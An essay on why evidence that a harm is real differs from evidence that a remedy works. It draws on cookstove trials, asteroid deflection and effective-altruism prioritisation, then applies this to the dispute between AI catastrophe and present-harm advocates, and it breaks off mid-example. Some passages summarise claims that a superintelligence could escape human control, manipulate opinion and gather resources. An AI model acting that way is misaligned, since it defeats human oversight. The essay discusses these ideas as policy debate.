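# Certainty about a problem and certainty about its remedy in choosing causes, with the dispute over AI harms as the test case

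## Why a real harm and a working remedy are separate questions

Governments, charities and individuals choosing among social problems have to judge how serious each problem is and whether anything they could fund would reduce it. These judgements need different evidence. Death records, surveys and court files can establish a harm, but to learn whether a remedy works, researchers usually have to compare people who received it with similar people who did not. This distinction is familiar in public health and in research on social programs. It also matters in the newer debate over whether money and attention should go to harms that artificial intelligence (AI) systems already cause or to catastrophes they might cause later.

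Smoke from cooking fires shows how much certainty about a harm can differ from certainty about its remedy. About 2.1 billion people cook over open fires or on inefficient stoves that burn wood, dung, coal or kerosene. The World Health Organization (WHO) attributes 2.9 million deaths in 2021 to the resulting household air pollution, including over 309,000 among children under five. Hardly anyone in public health disputes that the smoke does harm. The obvious remedy is a cleaner stove.

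The Household Air Pollution Intervention Network (HAPIN) trial was an unusually thorough test of that remedy. *Liquefied petroleum gas or biomass cooking and severe infant pneumonia* (McCollum, McCracken and colleagues, 2024) reports the results. The trial randomly assigned 3,200 pregnant women in India, Guatemala, Peru and Rwanda either to receive a free gas stove and free fuel or to continue cooking as before. The women given gas stoves used them, and the median household lit its old stove on only 0.4% of monitored days. Their infants' median exposure to fine particles was 24.2 micrograms per cubic metre, compared with 66.0 in the other group. Yet staff counted 85 episodes of severe pneumonia among infants in the gas-stove homes and 90 among the others, a rate ratio of 0.96. The confidence interval ran from 0.64 to 1.44, so the trial doesn't rule out a worthwhile benefit or some harm.

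The trial's other main outcomes did not clearly improve either. According to *Exposure–response relationships for personal exposure to fine particulate matter*, mean birth weight was 2,921 grams with gas and 2,898 without, a difference that chance could explain. Stunting did not differ between the groups. Peel, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *Liquefied Petroleum Gas or Biomass for Cooking and Effects on Blood Pressure*, found no clear change in the systolic blood pressure of older women in the same households.

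This evidence does not prove that clean stoves are ineffective. The newer Poriborton trial, reported in *Impact of cooking with liquefied petroleum gas compared with traditional cooking practices*, found fewer deaths around birth. The paper calls this result promising but acknowledges that its confidence intervals include no effect. *A Systematic Review and Meta-Analysis Assessing the Impact of Improved Cookstove Technology* (Dillon, Reigh and colleagues, 2025), which covers sub-Saharan Africa, starts from the premise that the health effects of improved stoves are unclear.

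### Two kinds of certainty

Problem certainty is the degree of confidence that a harm of a stated size exists or will occur. Intervention certainty is the degree of confidence that a given measure would reduce the harm if the harm is real. Because the second definition is conditional, someone can assess a remedy for an event that may never happen.

Certainty about a problem covers at least three questions: whether the harm happens, how often it happens, and how bad it is. It is possible to be confident about one and unsure about the others. The finding that cooking smoke kills people is about as secure as any in environmental health, but the number of deaths is less certain. WHO's figure for deaths of young children in 2021 is 309,000, while *Long-term effects of cooking with liquefied petroleum gas or biomass* cites an estimate of 500,000 for the same year, over 60% more.

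Setting the two certainties against each other gives four combinations.

| | Remedy with good evidence behind it | Remedy that failed, or whose worth is in dispute |
|---|---|---|
| Harm established and under way | Malaria, and insecticide-treated bed nets | Youth offending, and prison visits meant to frighten teenagers out of crime |
| Harm unlikely in any one year, or in dispute | A large asteroid strike, and deflection by spacecraft | AI catastrophe, and current proposals for preventing it |

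Malaria kills hundreds of thousands of people a year, and randomised trials have shown that treated nets save children's lives. Youth crime is also a real problem, but teenagers taken to meet prisoners went on to offend at least as much as those who weren't.

The asteroid case shows that people can test a remedy for a disaster none of them has lived through. According to the Planetary Society's *When to worry about an asteroid impact*, bodies 50 to 150 metres across, large enough to destroy a city, strike up to once every thousand years. NASA researchers quoted in *Earth is safe from a devastating asteroid impact for 1,000 years (probably)* estimate that bodies of a kilometre or more, whose debris could block sunlight and cause famine, strike about once every 700,000 years.

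On 26 September 2022 NASA crashed its DART spacecraft into Dimorphos, a small asteroid that orbits a larger one and posed no threat to anyone. NASA had defined success as changing Dimorphos's orbital period by at least 73 seconds. Two weeks after the impact, NASA (2022) announced that the period had shortened by 32 minutes, give or take two, from 11 hours and 55 minutes. *Orbital Period Change of Dimorphos Due to the DART Kinetic Impact* (Thomas, Naidu, Scheirich et al., 2023) revised the change to 33.0 minutes, and *A change of the rotation period of asteroid (65803) Didymos* (2026) cites a further refinement to 33.24.

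The spacecraft's momentum would have accounted for about seven of those minutes. Recoil from rock thrown off the surface supplied most of the rest. How much rock flies off depends on what an asteroid is made of, which is one reason to call deflection tested but not dependable. The European Space Agency (2026) sent a second probe, Hera, because the first mission had left Dimorphos's mass, structure and condition after the impact unknown. According to IT-Online's *Hera reveals stadium-sized crater from controlled asteroid impact* (2026), Hera found one face of the asteroid flattened into a crater, the whole body tumbling, and hundreds of boulders in orbit nearby. Dimorphos is 151 metres wide, and a one-kilometre asteroid has roughly 290 times the volume. The evidence for deflection is therefore much better for asteroids that could destroy a city than for those that could cause famine across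 a continent.

The two entries in the bottom row differ in how much people agree about their probability. Astronomers broadly agree on how often large asteroids hit Earth, and the chance in any given year is small. People disagree about the probability of AI catastrophe, which some put high and others close to nil, and about whether any current measure would lower it.

### Importance, tractability and neglectedness

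A framework from effective altruism, a movement that tries to do as much good as possible with limited money and time, separates similar questions. Holden Karnofsky devised the first version around 2013 at GiveWell Labs, a grant-making project that later became Open Philanthropy and is now Coefficient Giving. The careers charity 80,000 Hours then made it quantitative. The framework has three parts.

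Importance, or scale, is the good that solving the whole problem would do. 80,000 Hours' *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact* gives the example that ending cancer, which causes 8% of ill health worldwide, would do more good than ending malaria, which causes 2.7%. Tractability, or solvability, is the expected share of a problem that would be solved by a given proportional increase in resources, typically a doubling. Neglectedness is how few resources already go to a problem. An extra million dollars doubles the resources of a field that spends a million, but adds only 0.1% to those of a field that spends a billion.

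Ageing scores very differently on the three. According to 80,000 Hours, almost two thirds of global ill health results from it in some way, and only a handful of institutes work on its underlying causes. Many scientists also think it is extremely hard to do anything about. Ageing would rank near the top of any list based only on the size of the problem, but someone who asked what an extra research team might achieve this decade would hesitate to put it there. Childhood immunisation has the opposite difficulty. It works so well that governments and large foundations already pay for most of it, which leaves less for a new donor to add.

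Certainty about a problem affects its importance, and certainty about a remedy affects the problem's tractability, though neither pair matches exactly. Tractability also depends on what a remedy costs and on remedies nobody has invented. When 80,000 Hours' researchers score a problem, they ask whether any interventions have rigorous evidence behind them, and also whether unproven ones could be tested cheaply. A problem may therefore count as fairly tractable even if no remedy for it has succeeded in a trial.

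People rate problems and then fund particular measures, but a rating of a problem does not necessarily apply to every measure against it. *There can be highly neglected solutions to less-neglected problems* gives the example of climate change, which attracts a great deal of money overall, although, according to the essay, only a few organisations work on preserving rainforests.

### The five questions of program evaluation

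Professional evaluators of social programs separate the same matters for practical reasons. *Evaluation*, a textbook by Rossi, Lipsey and Henry now in its eighth edition, divides the work into five domains. Each builds on the one before, according to a guide from Mississippi State University Extension. The questions below apply the five domains to the gas stoves.

1. Need: is there a problem, how large is it, and whom does it affect? For cooking smoke, the estimates of deaths and the surveys of household fuel provide the answer.
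2. Program theory: why should this program change the outcome? The case for gas stoves rests on a chain of steps. Gas burns more cleanly than wood, so the family breathes fewer particles, so fewer infants fall ill.
3. Implementation: did the program reach people as planned, and did they use it? The HAPIN staff kept up fuel deliveries and fitted temperature sensors to the old stoves to find out.
4. Impact: what happened that would not have happened anyway? An impact evaluation compares what happened under a program with what would have happened without it. In HAPIN, the families who went on cooking with biomass stood in for the second half of that comparison.
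5. Efficiency: does the benefit justify the cost, given what else the money could buy? Here the stove researchers had no measured fall in pneumonia to set against the price of the fuel.

Documenting a harm does not establish that a remedy works. Ten thousand more case files on smoke-related illness would strengthen the evidence of need and might show where help should go first, but they would not show whether a cleaner stove reduces the illness.

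The fourth question is the easiest to answer wrongly. During the COVID-19 pandemic, the recorded incidence of severe pneumonia across the HAPIN sites fell by 77%, probably in large part because lockdowns kept respiratory viruses from spreading. An aid agency that handed out stoves just before the pandemic and compared illness before and after could have credited the stoves with much of that fall. The HAPIN researchers had a control group and found no sign that the stoves were responsible.

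An evaluation can show that a program had no benefit without showing why. Carol Weiss, a Harvard professor of education and a prominent writer on evaluation, told the Global Family Research Project that evaluators want to know why outcomes appear or fail to appear, but that their methods were not yet good enough to find out. She separated implementation theory, which describes what staff must deliver and how, from program theory, which describes how the delivery is supposed to produce the result. In an implementation failure, the idea may be sound but people did not receive the program properly, while in a theory failure they received it as intended and the expected result did not follow. Success can also be misread, and *Carol Weiss and Program Theory* considers a well-run program that gets good results through a mechanism its designers never had in mind.

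Stove research has examples of both kinds of failure. *Up in Smoke*, by Hanna, Duflo and Greenstone, followed Indian households for four years after they received an improved stove that had done well in the laboratory. The families used it irregularly and did not maintain it, and by the second year they were inhaling as much smoke as their neighbours. Their health did not improve, but that is little evidence of whether less smoke would have helped. This looks like implementation failure. In HAPIN, delivery went well and exposure fell by nearly two thirds, so the doubt shifts to the theory.

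The evaluation theorist Huey Chen warns that a bare finding of failure may also mean that the treatment was too weak or the measurement too insensitive. Both remain possible in HAPIN, where particle levels stayed above WHO's recommended limit and the confidence interval was wide. McCollum and colleagues add that most of the infants had been vaccinated against two leading causes of bacterial pneumonia, which may have left less illness for the stoves to prevent.

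Smoke may cause a smaller share of infant pneumonia than people had concluded from observational studies. If so, the trial is evidence about the size of the problem as well as about the remedy. Whether a harm is real and whether a remedy works are separate questions, but evidence about one can sometimes change how certain we should be about the other.

### The dispute over AI

People who worry about AI disagree over which of its dangers deserve attention. One camp works to prevent AI catastrophe, meaning an outcome on the scale of mass death, human extinction or permanent loss of human control. It includes technical safety researchers, some of the field's most eminent scientists and many effective altruists. They propose measures such as training methods to make AI systems act as their developers intend, pre-release tests for dangerous abilities, and legal limits on development.

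The other camp grew largely out of research on discrimination, civil rights and labour. Its members concentrate on documented AI harms, meaning injuries already traced to a system in use, such as the arrest of an innocent person after face-recognition software produced a false match. Two of its best-known figures are the computer scientist Timnit Gebru, who founded the Distributed AI Research Institute, and the linguist Emily Bender of the University of Washington. Many in this camp argue that focusing on AI catastrophe draws attention and resources away from present AI harms, which is often called the distraction argument. The division between the camps is rough, and some researchers work on both kinds of problem.

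In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, intensified the dispute with a one-sentence statement calling for the risk of extinction from AI to be treated as a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The signatories included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who had shared the Turing Award for their work on neural networks, and the chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. The statement gave no probability of extinction and endorsed no particular measure. Critics replied that some signatories were building the systems they warned about, and that people already injured by AI had a stronger claim on public attention. A record of wrongful arrests based on face recognition, for example, is strong evidence of need, but it cannot establish whether banning police use of the technology, setting an accuracy standard or requiring corroborating evidence would prevent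 further wrongful arrests.

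## What critics of AI catastrophe work say about documented harms

Critics who responded to the extinction statement of May 2023 usually began with people whom AI systems had already injured. Some also claimed that governments or companies could prevent such injuries now, and only that claim gives a funder or legislator a reason to expect results.

### Lists of harms

Alex Hanna, director of research at Gebru's institute, and Emily Bender make the case in Scientific American's *AI Causes Real Harm. Let's Focus on That over the End-of-Humanity Hype* (printed as "Theoretical AI Harms Are a Distraction"). They cite wrongful arrests, expanding surveillance, defamation and deepfake pornography. They also cite discrimination in housing, criminal justice and health care, software that cheats workers out of wages, and the strain on poorly paid contractors who label disturbing material so that chatbots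 won't reproduce it. They consider extinction by all-powerful machines a fantasy.

Hanna and Bender urge policymakers to draw on scholarship that investigates AI's harms, and they expect "solid policy" to follow from it. They do not name a law, technical standard or program that has reduced any of the harms they list. In program evaluators' terms, they call for more work on need and say almost nothing about impact. They may well have remedies in mind, and a magazine article of this length could hardly review trials. But a reader who wanted to help would not know whether to fund lawsuits against landlords, new rules for police or better conditions for data labellers.

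The AI Now Institute, a policy research organisation in New York, adds more examples in *The AI debate is happening in a cocoon*: people who wrongly lost health-care coverage, people whom authorities kept in custody based on software that claims to predict crime, and the Israeli military's use of AI to select targets in Gaza. In a June 2023 editorial, quoted in Price's *Big bang, low bar* (2024), the editors of *Nature* demanded "action to contain" actual risks instead of fearmongering about existential ones.

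Some of these harms are better documented than others. A wrongful arrest leaves a police record and often a lawsuit. AI's environmental impact is harder to measure. The Oxford Internet Institute's *No need to wait for the future* gives an estimate that a medium-sized data centre uses 360,000 gallons of water a day for cooling, but concedes that nobody outside the industry can be sure of AI's true impact because the necessary data are not public. It is highly certain that the environmental harm exists, but much less certain how large it is.

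### Claims that something can be done

In *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk* (2023), Richards, Agüera y Arcas and two colleagues say that rigorous studies have documented present harms and that "potential solutions have been proposed". Three of the four are academics in Canada, and the other is a vice president at Google. Their examples of harm are AI-generated images or videos of events that never happened and governments' use of face recognition to track people. For solutions, they cite the Montreal Declaration on Responsible AI and a set of recommendations from the World Economic Forum.

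Richards and colleagues describe these documents as calls to action. Even if a declaration is wise, it may be unclear whether anyone will follow it, or whether fewer people will get hurt if they do. It is more like the design for a cleaner stove than the results of the HAPIN trial. Richards and colleagues are more specific about manipulation. Since organisations already train people and write software to resist phishing, they argue, society should invest in AI literacy and in tools against AI-generated deception. A researcher could test that proposal by training one group, leaving another untrained and then trying to deceive both. They cite no such test, so their case for the remedy rests on an analogy with phishing, and its strength depends on how well anti-phishing training works.

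Sarah Myers West, managing director of the AI Now Institute, objects that focusing on controlling systems nobody has built yet "puts intervention way off on the horizon", when people need to tackle harms such as biased outputs and leaks of private information. In a remark to The Verge, she accuses people like Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, of similarly pushing accountability into the future. Deborah Raji, who studies how to audit algorithms, said in June 2023 that a science-fiction narrative was drawing people away from "tractable areas" they could start on at once.

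West and Raji have a good point about evidence. An investigator can examine a system that is already in use, a court can order its owner to withdraw it, and a researcher can compare places that adopted a safeguard with places that didn't. People who want to control a system that does not exist can do none of this. Work on present harms therefore gets quicker feedback, which should make it easier to find out what works, but that doesn't mean anyone has found out. Well-meaning officials could investigate youth crime just as easily, yet they began sending teenagers to meet prisoners without knowing whether the visits would help.

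Joy Buolamwini comes closer than most to naming measures. A computer scientist and founder of the Algorithmic Justice League, she showed that face-detection software failed to register her face until she put on a white mask (IEEE Spectrum, 2024). In an October 2023 essay that AIPressRoom reposted as *We need to focus on the AI harms that already exist*, she objects to people who minimise existing harms by calling hypothetical ones more important, because this shifts money and legislative attention away from existing harms. She doesn't oppose work to prevent deadly AI. She suggests that governments could ban lethal autonomous weapons, and that companies that claim to fear their AI tools might end humanity could stop releasing them.

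Buolamwini also told the radio station WFDD that she was encouraged by the safeguards in President Biden's executive order on AI, which included protection from algorithmic discrimination, systems that work as intended, and a person to turn to when they don't. These are recognisable interventions, but President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, so there was little time to see what it could achieve. Even a sound safeguard may fail in implementation if the next president can revoke it.

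Jenna Burrell, director of research at the nonprofit Data & Society, is franker about how hard these harms are to fix. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Ever-Receding Horizon of the Future* (2023), she lists racial bias in face recognition, privacy violations and the exploitation of workers, but concedes that many of these challenges "do not have easy solutions", especially ones that also protect profits. Her concession is a reason to consider the harms less tractable, at least until somebody finds a way past the companies' resistance, but not a reason to doubt that they are real.

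### The missing premise

In its barest form, the argument from documented harms has three steps.

1. AI systems already in use have injured people, and court files, audits and news investigations document the injuries.
2. Nobody has comparable documentation of an AI catastrophe.
3. Therefore money and attention should go to the documented harms first.

Someone could accept both premises and still reject the conclusion. By the same reasoning, a donor would have funded free gas stoves before the HAPIN trial had tested them. Certainty about a problem doesn't settle how to use resources without some view of what those resources would achieve.

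A defender of the critics could supply that view. The argument would then be longer and much better.

1. AI systems already in use cause serious injuries, and the documentation is good.
2. Particular measures, such as banning a use or requiring independent tests before sale, would substantially reduce those injuries, and more money or attention would help bring the measures about.
3. An AI catastrophe is either very improbable or not something that any available measure has much chance of preventing.
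4. Work on documented harms and work on catastrophe draw on some of the same money, staff or legislative time.
5. The far greater size of a catastrophe does not make up for its low probability or for the weakness of the measures against it.
6. Therefore the next dollar or hour that could go to either should go to documented harms.

Hanna and Bender leave out the premise about remedies, Richards and colleagues assert it, and West and Raji imply it. Supporting it would require separate evidence for each measure, because we can learn little about what would work against deepfake pornography from a test that works for hiring software.

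For some harms, it is fairly easy to show that a remedy would work. If face-recognition software leads police to the wrong person, we don't need a randomised trial to know that a force that gives up the software will make no further arrests based on its matches. Hanna and Bender end with a plea for people not to use the technology to hurt others, and they may think abstention is too obvious a remedy to need defending. But the total number of wrongful arrests could fall by less than the number that began with a false match. A force might ignore a ban, or it might give up the software and rely more on eyewitnesses, who also pick out innocent people.

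The argument also depends less on how well its remedies work if catastrophe is extremely unlikely. Someone who thinks the chance is practically nil will prefer almost any measure against a real harm, even one with a modest prospect of success, because they expect work on catastrophe to prevent nothing. Most of the critics hold something close to this view, which helps explain their silence about remedies. They would still need evidence that their remedies work to persuade anyone who puts the chance of catastrophe at a few per cent, or a donor who could spend the same money on bed nets.

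### Objections with other foundations

Much of the critics' case against catastrophe work does not depend on documented harms, most importantly their claim that catastrophe is improbable. Richards and colleagues observe that when one species has wiped out another, it has done so by competing for resources, by hunting and over-consumption, or by changing the environment. They argue that AI, as it stood when they wrote, could do none of these, and that it would depend on people for electricity, chips and repairs until machines ran everything from mines to power stations. El Louadi (2025), in *Humanity in the Age of AI*, challenges two more recent predictions of disaster, the scenario *AI 2027* and the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. He examines the steps in the argument he says both rely on: AI improves itself explosively, becomes superintelligent and then turns out to have lethally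 wrong goals.

If these critics are right that an AI catastrophe is very unlikely, the case for working to prevent one is weaker, regardless of what anyone discovers about remedies. Richards and colleagues compare the danger to an asteroid strike, on which governments spend little because it is so improbable. The comparison supports a small budget, but it also shows that an unlikely danger can justify some spending when there is a remedy to test, as there was when NASA moved the asteroid Dimorphos. Richards and colleagues themselves say that some research on unlikely causes of extinction is worthwhile, and they object only to making AI extinction a global priority.

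They also reject what they call an AI version of Pascal's wager, the argument that one should believe in God because the penalty for wrongly disbelieving is eternal. If someone treats extinction as an infinite loss, any probability above zero makes the expected loss infinite, and extinction outranks every lesser problem. The criticism is sound against infinite values, but it has less force against people who treat extinction as a very large but finite loss and give it a probability of several per cent. Price replies that the probabilities people actually claim for AI disaster are "very far from tiny", though whether those probabilities deserve any trust is also disputed.

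Other objections concern who profits from talk of powerful AI. Burrell notes that Altman signed the extinction statement just as the European Union was moving towards binding rules on copyright, privacy and police use of AI, and that he had suggested his company might leave Europe because of them. She suspects that predictions of a frightening future suit companies because they create urgency and nobody can disprove them. AI Now Institute's *The AGI Mythology* extends this suspicion to companies' promises. It argues that their constant assurances that artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people across most mental tasks) is months or weeks away tilt many debates about how AI affects society. *Nature*'s editors likewise thought that talk of an all-powerful machine encouraged investment and weakened the case for regulation.

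A company's motives are a good reason to discount its testimony, but they don't show that the danger is imaginary. Many of the statement's signatories had no AI company to promote. Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, add that industries facing regulation have usually played down the danger of their products, as tobacco and energy companies did.

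In *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?*, Lazar, Howard and Narayanan (2023) argue from history that the greatest risks from technology come from the people who control it. This makes concentrated power part of the danger, which gives the worry about companies a firmer basis than guesses about why an executive signed a statement. It also affects the choice of remedy, because giving control of advanced AI to a few trusted firms would make the problem worse.

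Some critics appeal to fairness. Writers at the Oxford Internet Institute say that dwelling on imagined risks "does a disservice" to people the technology affects now. Someone who has suffered an injustice may have a claim to redress even if the same money would prevent more suffering elsewhere, but this argument still requires a form of redress that the victim can obtain.

Richards and colleagues also complain that research on catastrophe yields nothing practical. Their specific target is predicting how a superintelligent AI might manipulate people, which they say "doesn't offer concrete mitigation strategies or regulatory steps". Yet they propose several remedies for catastrophe elsewhere in the same article. They want governments to keep autonomous AI out of the nuclear chain of command, to refuse to build autonomous weapons of mass destruction, and to treat each stage of automating the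 economy as a checkpoint at which people can intervene. If the checkpoints would work, catastrophe is more tractable than they suggest.

### Whether talk of catastrophe distracts

The distraction argument depends on attention being limited, and Richards and colleagues explain more fully than most how that limit might work. Legislatures pass only so many laws a year, and academics can study only so many risks. People also take cues from one another about what deserves notice, which concentrates public discussion on a few subjects. Rules for distant dangers may also interfere with other rules. Limits on the open release of AI models might help keep an uncontrollable system from emerging, but they could make models harder to inspect and monopolies harder to prevent.

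They then claim that putting extinction first may weaken efforts against known harms, but that the reverse "is not true". Limited attention alone cannot support this asymmetry, because an hour that a parliamentary committee spends on deepfakes is also an hour it doesn't spend on runaway AI. The asymmetry would hold only if work on present harms also protected people against catastrophe, while work on catastrophe did little for present victims.

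Swoboda and colleagues turn the wider argument into two premises and a conclusion.

1. Talk of existential risk from AI increases hype and investment, helps technology executives dominate policy discussions while they advocate self-regulation, lets AI companies frame public debate around the future, and leads politicians to concentrate on laws for future systems.
2. If it has these effects, it distracts from addressing the real harms that AI causes today.
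3. Therefore it distracts from addressing those harms.

The argument has no premise that anyone knows how to reduce the harms. Even if it succeeded, it would show only that present harms receive less attention than they otherwise would. Victims are worse off for this if the missing attention would have led to a measure that worked, and the argument assumes that it would have.

Swoboda and colleagues reject the distraction argument on other grounds. For each alleged effect, they ask whether it exists, whether talk of catastrophe causes it, and whether it would pull effort away from present harms. Investment in generative AI grew nearly eightfold from its 2022 level, to $25.2 billion, but they think the release of ChatGPT explains both the investment and the alarm. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed several bills on deepfakes and other fake content and vetoed one about catastrophic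 risk from the largest models. Google took its Gemini image generator offline because its pictures were biased and historically inaccurate, which suggests that the company also cares about present harms. Swoboda and colleagues also cite a 2023 analysis which found that interest in AI ethics, measured by Google searches, held steady or grew, and that funders kept supporting organisations that work on it.

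They conclude that claims of distraction are "largely unsupported", though they allow that some distraction could occur. That is a fair reading of thin evidence. Nobody knows which bills Newsom would have received, or signed, if no one had mentioned extinction. Searches for AI ethics might have grown faster without the competition. One of the seven authors, Risto Uuk, also works for the Future of Life Institute, which organised a 2023 letter calling for a pause in the development of the most powerful systems.

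An experiment can supply the missing comparison for public opinion. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, ran three online surveys of 10,800 people in total between February and June 2024. Most lived in the United States and 1,500 in the United Kingdom. They assigned each participant to read five news headlines with their opening lines, about existential risk, immediate harms or the benefits of AI, or to read none. ChatGPT rewrote real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that differences in tone would not affect the results. Participants then rated what AI was capable of causing, how likely various outcomes were and how much each would matter.

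Headlines about extinction raised ratings of AI's capacity to cause it by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first survey and by 0.25 in the last. They did not consistently reduce concern about immediate harms. In the first survey they raised the rating of AI's capacity to cause such harms by 0.18 points, though the increase in the last survey was small enough to be due to chance. In every group of the last and largest survey, participants thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and more likely to cause them.

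In the second survey, however, people who had read about extinction rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. This difference fell just short of the usual threshold for significance after Hoes and Gilardi adjusted for the number of hypotheses they were testing. When they repeated the measurement on a larger sample in the third survey, they found a difference of 0.11 points in the opposite direction, which was also not significant. The replication makes this kind of distraction less likely, but both surveys could have missed a small effect.

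*Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, goes too far in treating the experiment as having refuted the distraction claim altogether. Participants could give every danger a high score, whereas a legislature that schedules one hearing may have to postpone another. Reading a few headlines in one survey also differs from following years of news coverage. Hoes and Gilardi found that talk of extinction doesn't make ordinary people care less about present harms, but the critics were complaining at least as much about regulators, funders and lawmakers.

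Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue that messages about existential risk have not produced sustained mobilisation, partly because people avoid thinking about death and have trouble picturing exponential growth. They say concern rises more readily when campaigners talk about jobs, relationships and mental health. If they are right, extinction competes poorly with other issues for public attention, though it may compete better for the attention of ministers and philanthropists.

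### The same gap among advocates of catastrophe work

People who fear an AI catastrophe can also move too quickly from the problem to the remedy. The signatories of the extinction statement did so when they called for the risk to be made a priority without naming a measure to reduce it. Hanna and Bender also moved too quickly, but they had some excuse because the harms they described were already happening.

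In a more careful argument of this kind, Price, a philosopher at the University of Cambridge, says that the more disastrous a possible failure is, the less likely it must be before anyone can safely ignore it. His example is the space shuttle *Challenger*. Engineers at Thiokol, which supplied the rubber seals in the shuttle's booster rockets, warned in 1986 that the seals might fail in the cold. Under pressure from NASA, the company's managers overruled them, and seven people died. For a technology that might kill everyone, Price suggests accepting a risk no higher than that of a serious accident on a commercial flight, which he puts at about one in ten million.

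Price accuses *Nature*'s editors of dismissing a warning, and his principle is a good reason not to do that. He also says the principle has implications for how people should allocate time and resources, but here he relies partly on his examples where he needs an argument about remedies. The engineers knew that waiting for warmer weather would prevent the accident they feared. The captain of the *Titanic*, Price's other example, could have slowed down. In both cases somebody with authority had an easy and reliable remedy. Price acknowledges that no institution yet has such authority over AI. His principle can justify listening to the experts and paying for an investigation, but it isn't enough to determine how much money a proposed safeguard deserves if nobody knows whether the safeguard works.

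The counterpart to delaying a launch is to stop building more powerful AI. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first people to write at length about the danger, argued in *Time* in March 2023 that AI development should be shut down because it threatens humanity. He and Nate Soares called for an international halt in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). According to El Louadi, they treat disaster as almost certain if superintelligence arrives.

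If people who warn of AI catastrophe are right about the danger, a halt that everyone observed would almost certainly work, because nobody would build the dangerous systems. Evaluators would say that the program theory is simple but the implementation is extremely hard. Governments would have to agree on what to prohibit, detect secret projects and deal with countries that refused to take part. Evidence of danger could help somewhat, because a government that expected to perish would have more reason to comply, but it would not help inspectors find a hidden data centre.

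Some of the people who are least worried also assume that a simple remedy would work. The psychologist Steven Pinker, whom Swoboda and colleagues quote, says the answer to a malevolent and all-powerful computer is "straightforward: don't build one". Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, once asked whether people wouldn't notice that an AI was exterminating them and switch it off, though he has since become more worried. Pinker and Yudkowsky propose the same remedy, but Pinker expects people to adopt it without much trouble. Neither Pinker's confidence nor Yudkowsky's alarm is evidence that a halt would last.

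Swoboda and colleagues doubt that people could regain control once a superintelligence existed. They argue that it could make money on financial markets, manipulate public opinion and acquire resources without human help. This claim follows fairly directly from defining a superintelligence as something that greatly exceeds humans in almost every domain, but nobody has been able to observe whether a real system would match that definition. They see more promise in acting beforehand and describe the Future of Life Institute's proposed six-month pause as a practical use of a checkpoint, but they say people disagree about which checkpoints offer the best chance.

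Other advocates address tractability directly, as 80,000 Hours' framework requires. Brauner and Chan take the risk of extinction seriously, and they argue in *AI Poses Doomsday Risks* that addressing AI's current problems could also help prevent extinction. Richards and colleagues, arguing from the opposite side, reach almost the same position when they say that dealing with probable harms may prevent the improbable one. If a single measure reduced both dangers, people could fund it without first settling which one deserved priority.

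Sceptics sometimes rest their whole case on this overlap. Swoboda and colleagues reconstruct it as the argument from human frailty, which holds that AI endangers humanity only through human recklessness, ignorance or malice, that society already has reasons to reduce those failings, and that it therefore has little need to spend much on scenarios of machine takeover. They reply that people may have to study such scenarios to learn which failings matter most, and that a remedy that depends on making people wiser may not be available. Not every useful measure will address both present harms and catastrophic risks. They point out that removing biased and abusive material from a model's training data might spare some people discrimination but do nothing to stop a more capable system from escaping human control.

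## How the two uncertainties combine in an estimate of value

A donor who wants to compare work on an established harm with work on a disputed one needs a common measure, such as the number of lives that an extra million dollars would save on average. 80,000 Hours gets one by defining importance, tractability and neglectedness as ratios and multiplying them:

- Importance = good done / % of the problem solved
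- Tractability = % of the problem solved / % increase in resources
- Neglectedness = % increase in resources / extra person or dollar

The bottom of each ratio cancels the top of the next, which leaves the good done per extra person or dollar.

Suppose that ending a disease would save 100,000 years of healthy life, that the world spends $10 million a year on it, and that doubling this budget would eliminate a tenth of the disease. Eliminating 1% of the disease would then save 1,000 healthy years. If each added dollar achieves the same amount, each 1% rise in spending eliminates 0.1% of the disease. An extra $1 million is a 10% rise, so it eliminates 1% of the disease and saves 1,000 healthy years, at $1,000 per year saved.

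The three ideas are older than the equation. GiveWell (2013) set out Holden Karnofsky's early version. GiveWell planned to ask what each problem was, what interventions were possible and who else was working on it, and it looked for causes that received unusually little philanthropic money relative to their importance and tractability. According to EA Forum's *ITN framework*, Owen Cotton-Barratt supplied the formal definitions in late 2014. That December, *Estimating cost-effectiveness for problems of unknown difficulty* (Cotton-Barratt, 2014) derived a similar formula for research that might turn out to be easy or nearly impossible.

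Splitting the estimate into three ratios is useful when people have some idea of a problem's size, its budget and how much doubling that budget might help, but no direct sense of what a thousand dollars would buy. Anyone who knew all three ratios exactly would already know the answer. Even when the split is useful, according to the essay *Effective Altruism*, very few people try to solve the equation with numbers. 80,000 Hours uses rough scores, in which two extra points mean a tenfold difference. It has reasonable confidence in a ranking only when two problems are at least four points, or a hundredfold, apart.

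### Where each doubt enters

None of the three ratios is a probability that the harm is real, so an assessor who doubts the harm has to include that doubt in importance, by multiplying the good a solution would do by the probability that the problem exists. 80,000 Hours' scoring table for scale applies this method to human extinction. Removing a 10% risk earns 16 points and removing a 1% risk earns 14, and the two-point gap represents a tenfold difference in scale, although extinction would be equally bad in both cases.

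A score of this kind doesn't show how sure the assessor was that the harm would occur. A disease that will certainly kill 1,000 people and a one-in-a-thousand chance of an accident that would kill a million have the same expected death toll, so they would get the same score for scale.

Doubt about the remedy belongs in the estimate of tractability. A project with a 10% chance of solving an entire problem scores the same as one that would definitely reduce the problem by 10%. 80,000 Hours concedes that a risk-averse person may not value the two equally, but considers the equivalence a good approximation. It also starts by assuming that an intervention isn't very effective, and raises its estimate of effectiveness only as far as the evidence warrants.

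Tractability is a share of the problem, so it does not depend on the problem's size. Forethought's *Is Flourishing Predetermined?* (2026) compares two efforts to secure a good outcome, one raising its probability from 98% to 99% and the other from 80% to 90%. Each closes half of the remaining gap, so they are equally tractable, though the second raises the probability by ten times as much. That difference belongs under importance. Doubt about whether a harm exists also belongs there, so an assessor who lowers the remedy's tractability score for the same reason counts that doubt twice.

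The following example uses invented numbers. Two harms would each kill 1,000 people if they were real, and their remedies would cost the same. Each remedy either works and prevents all the deaths or fails and prevents none.

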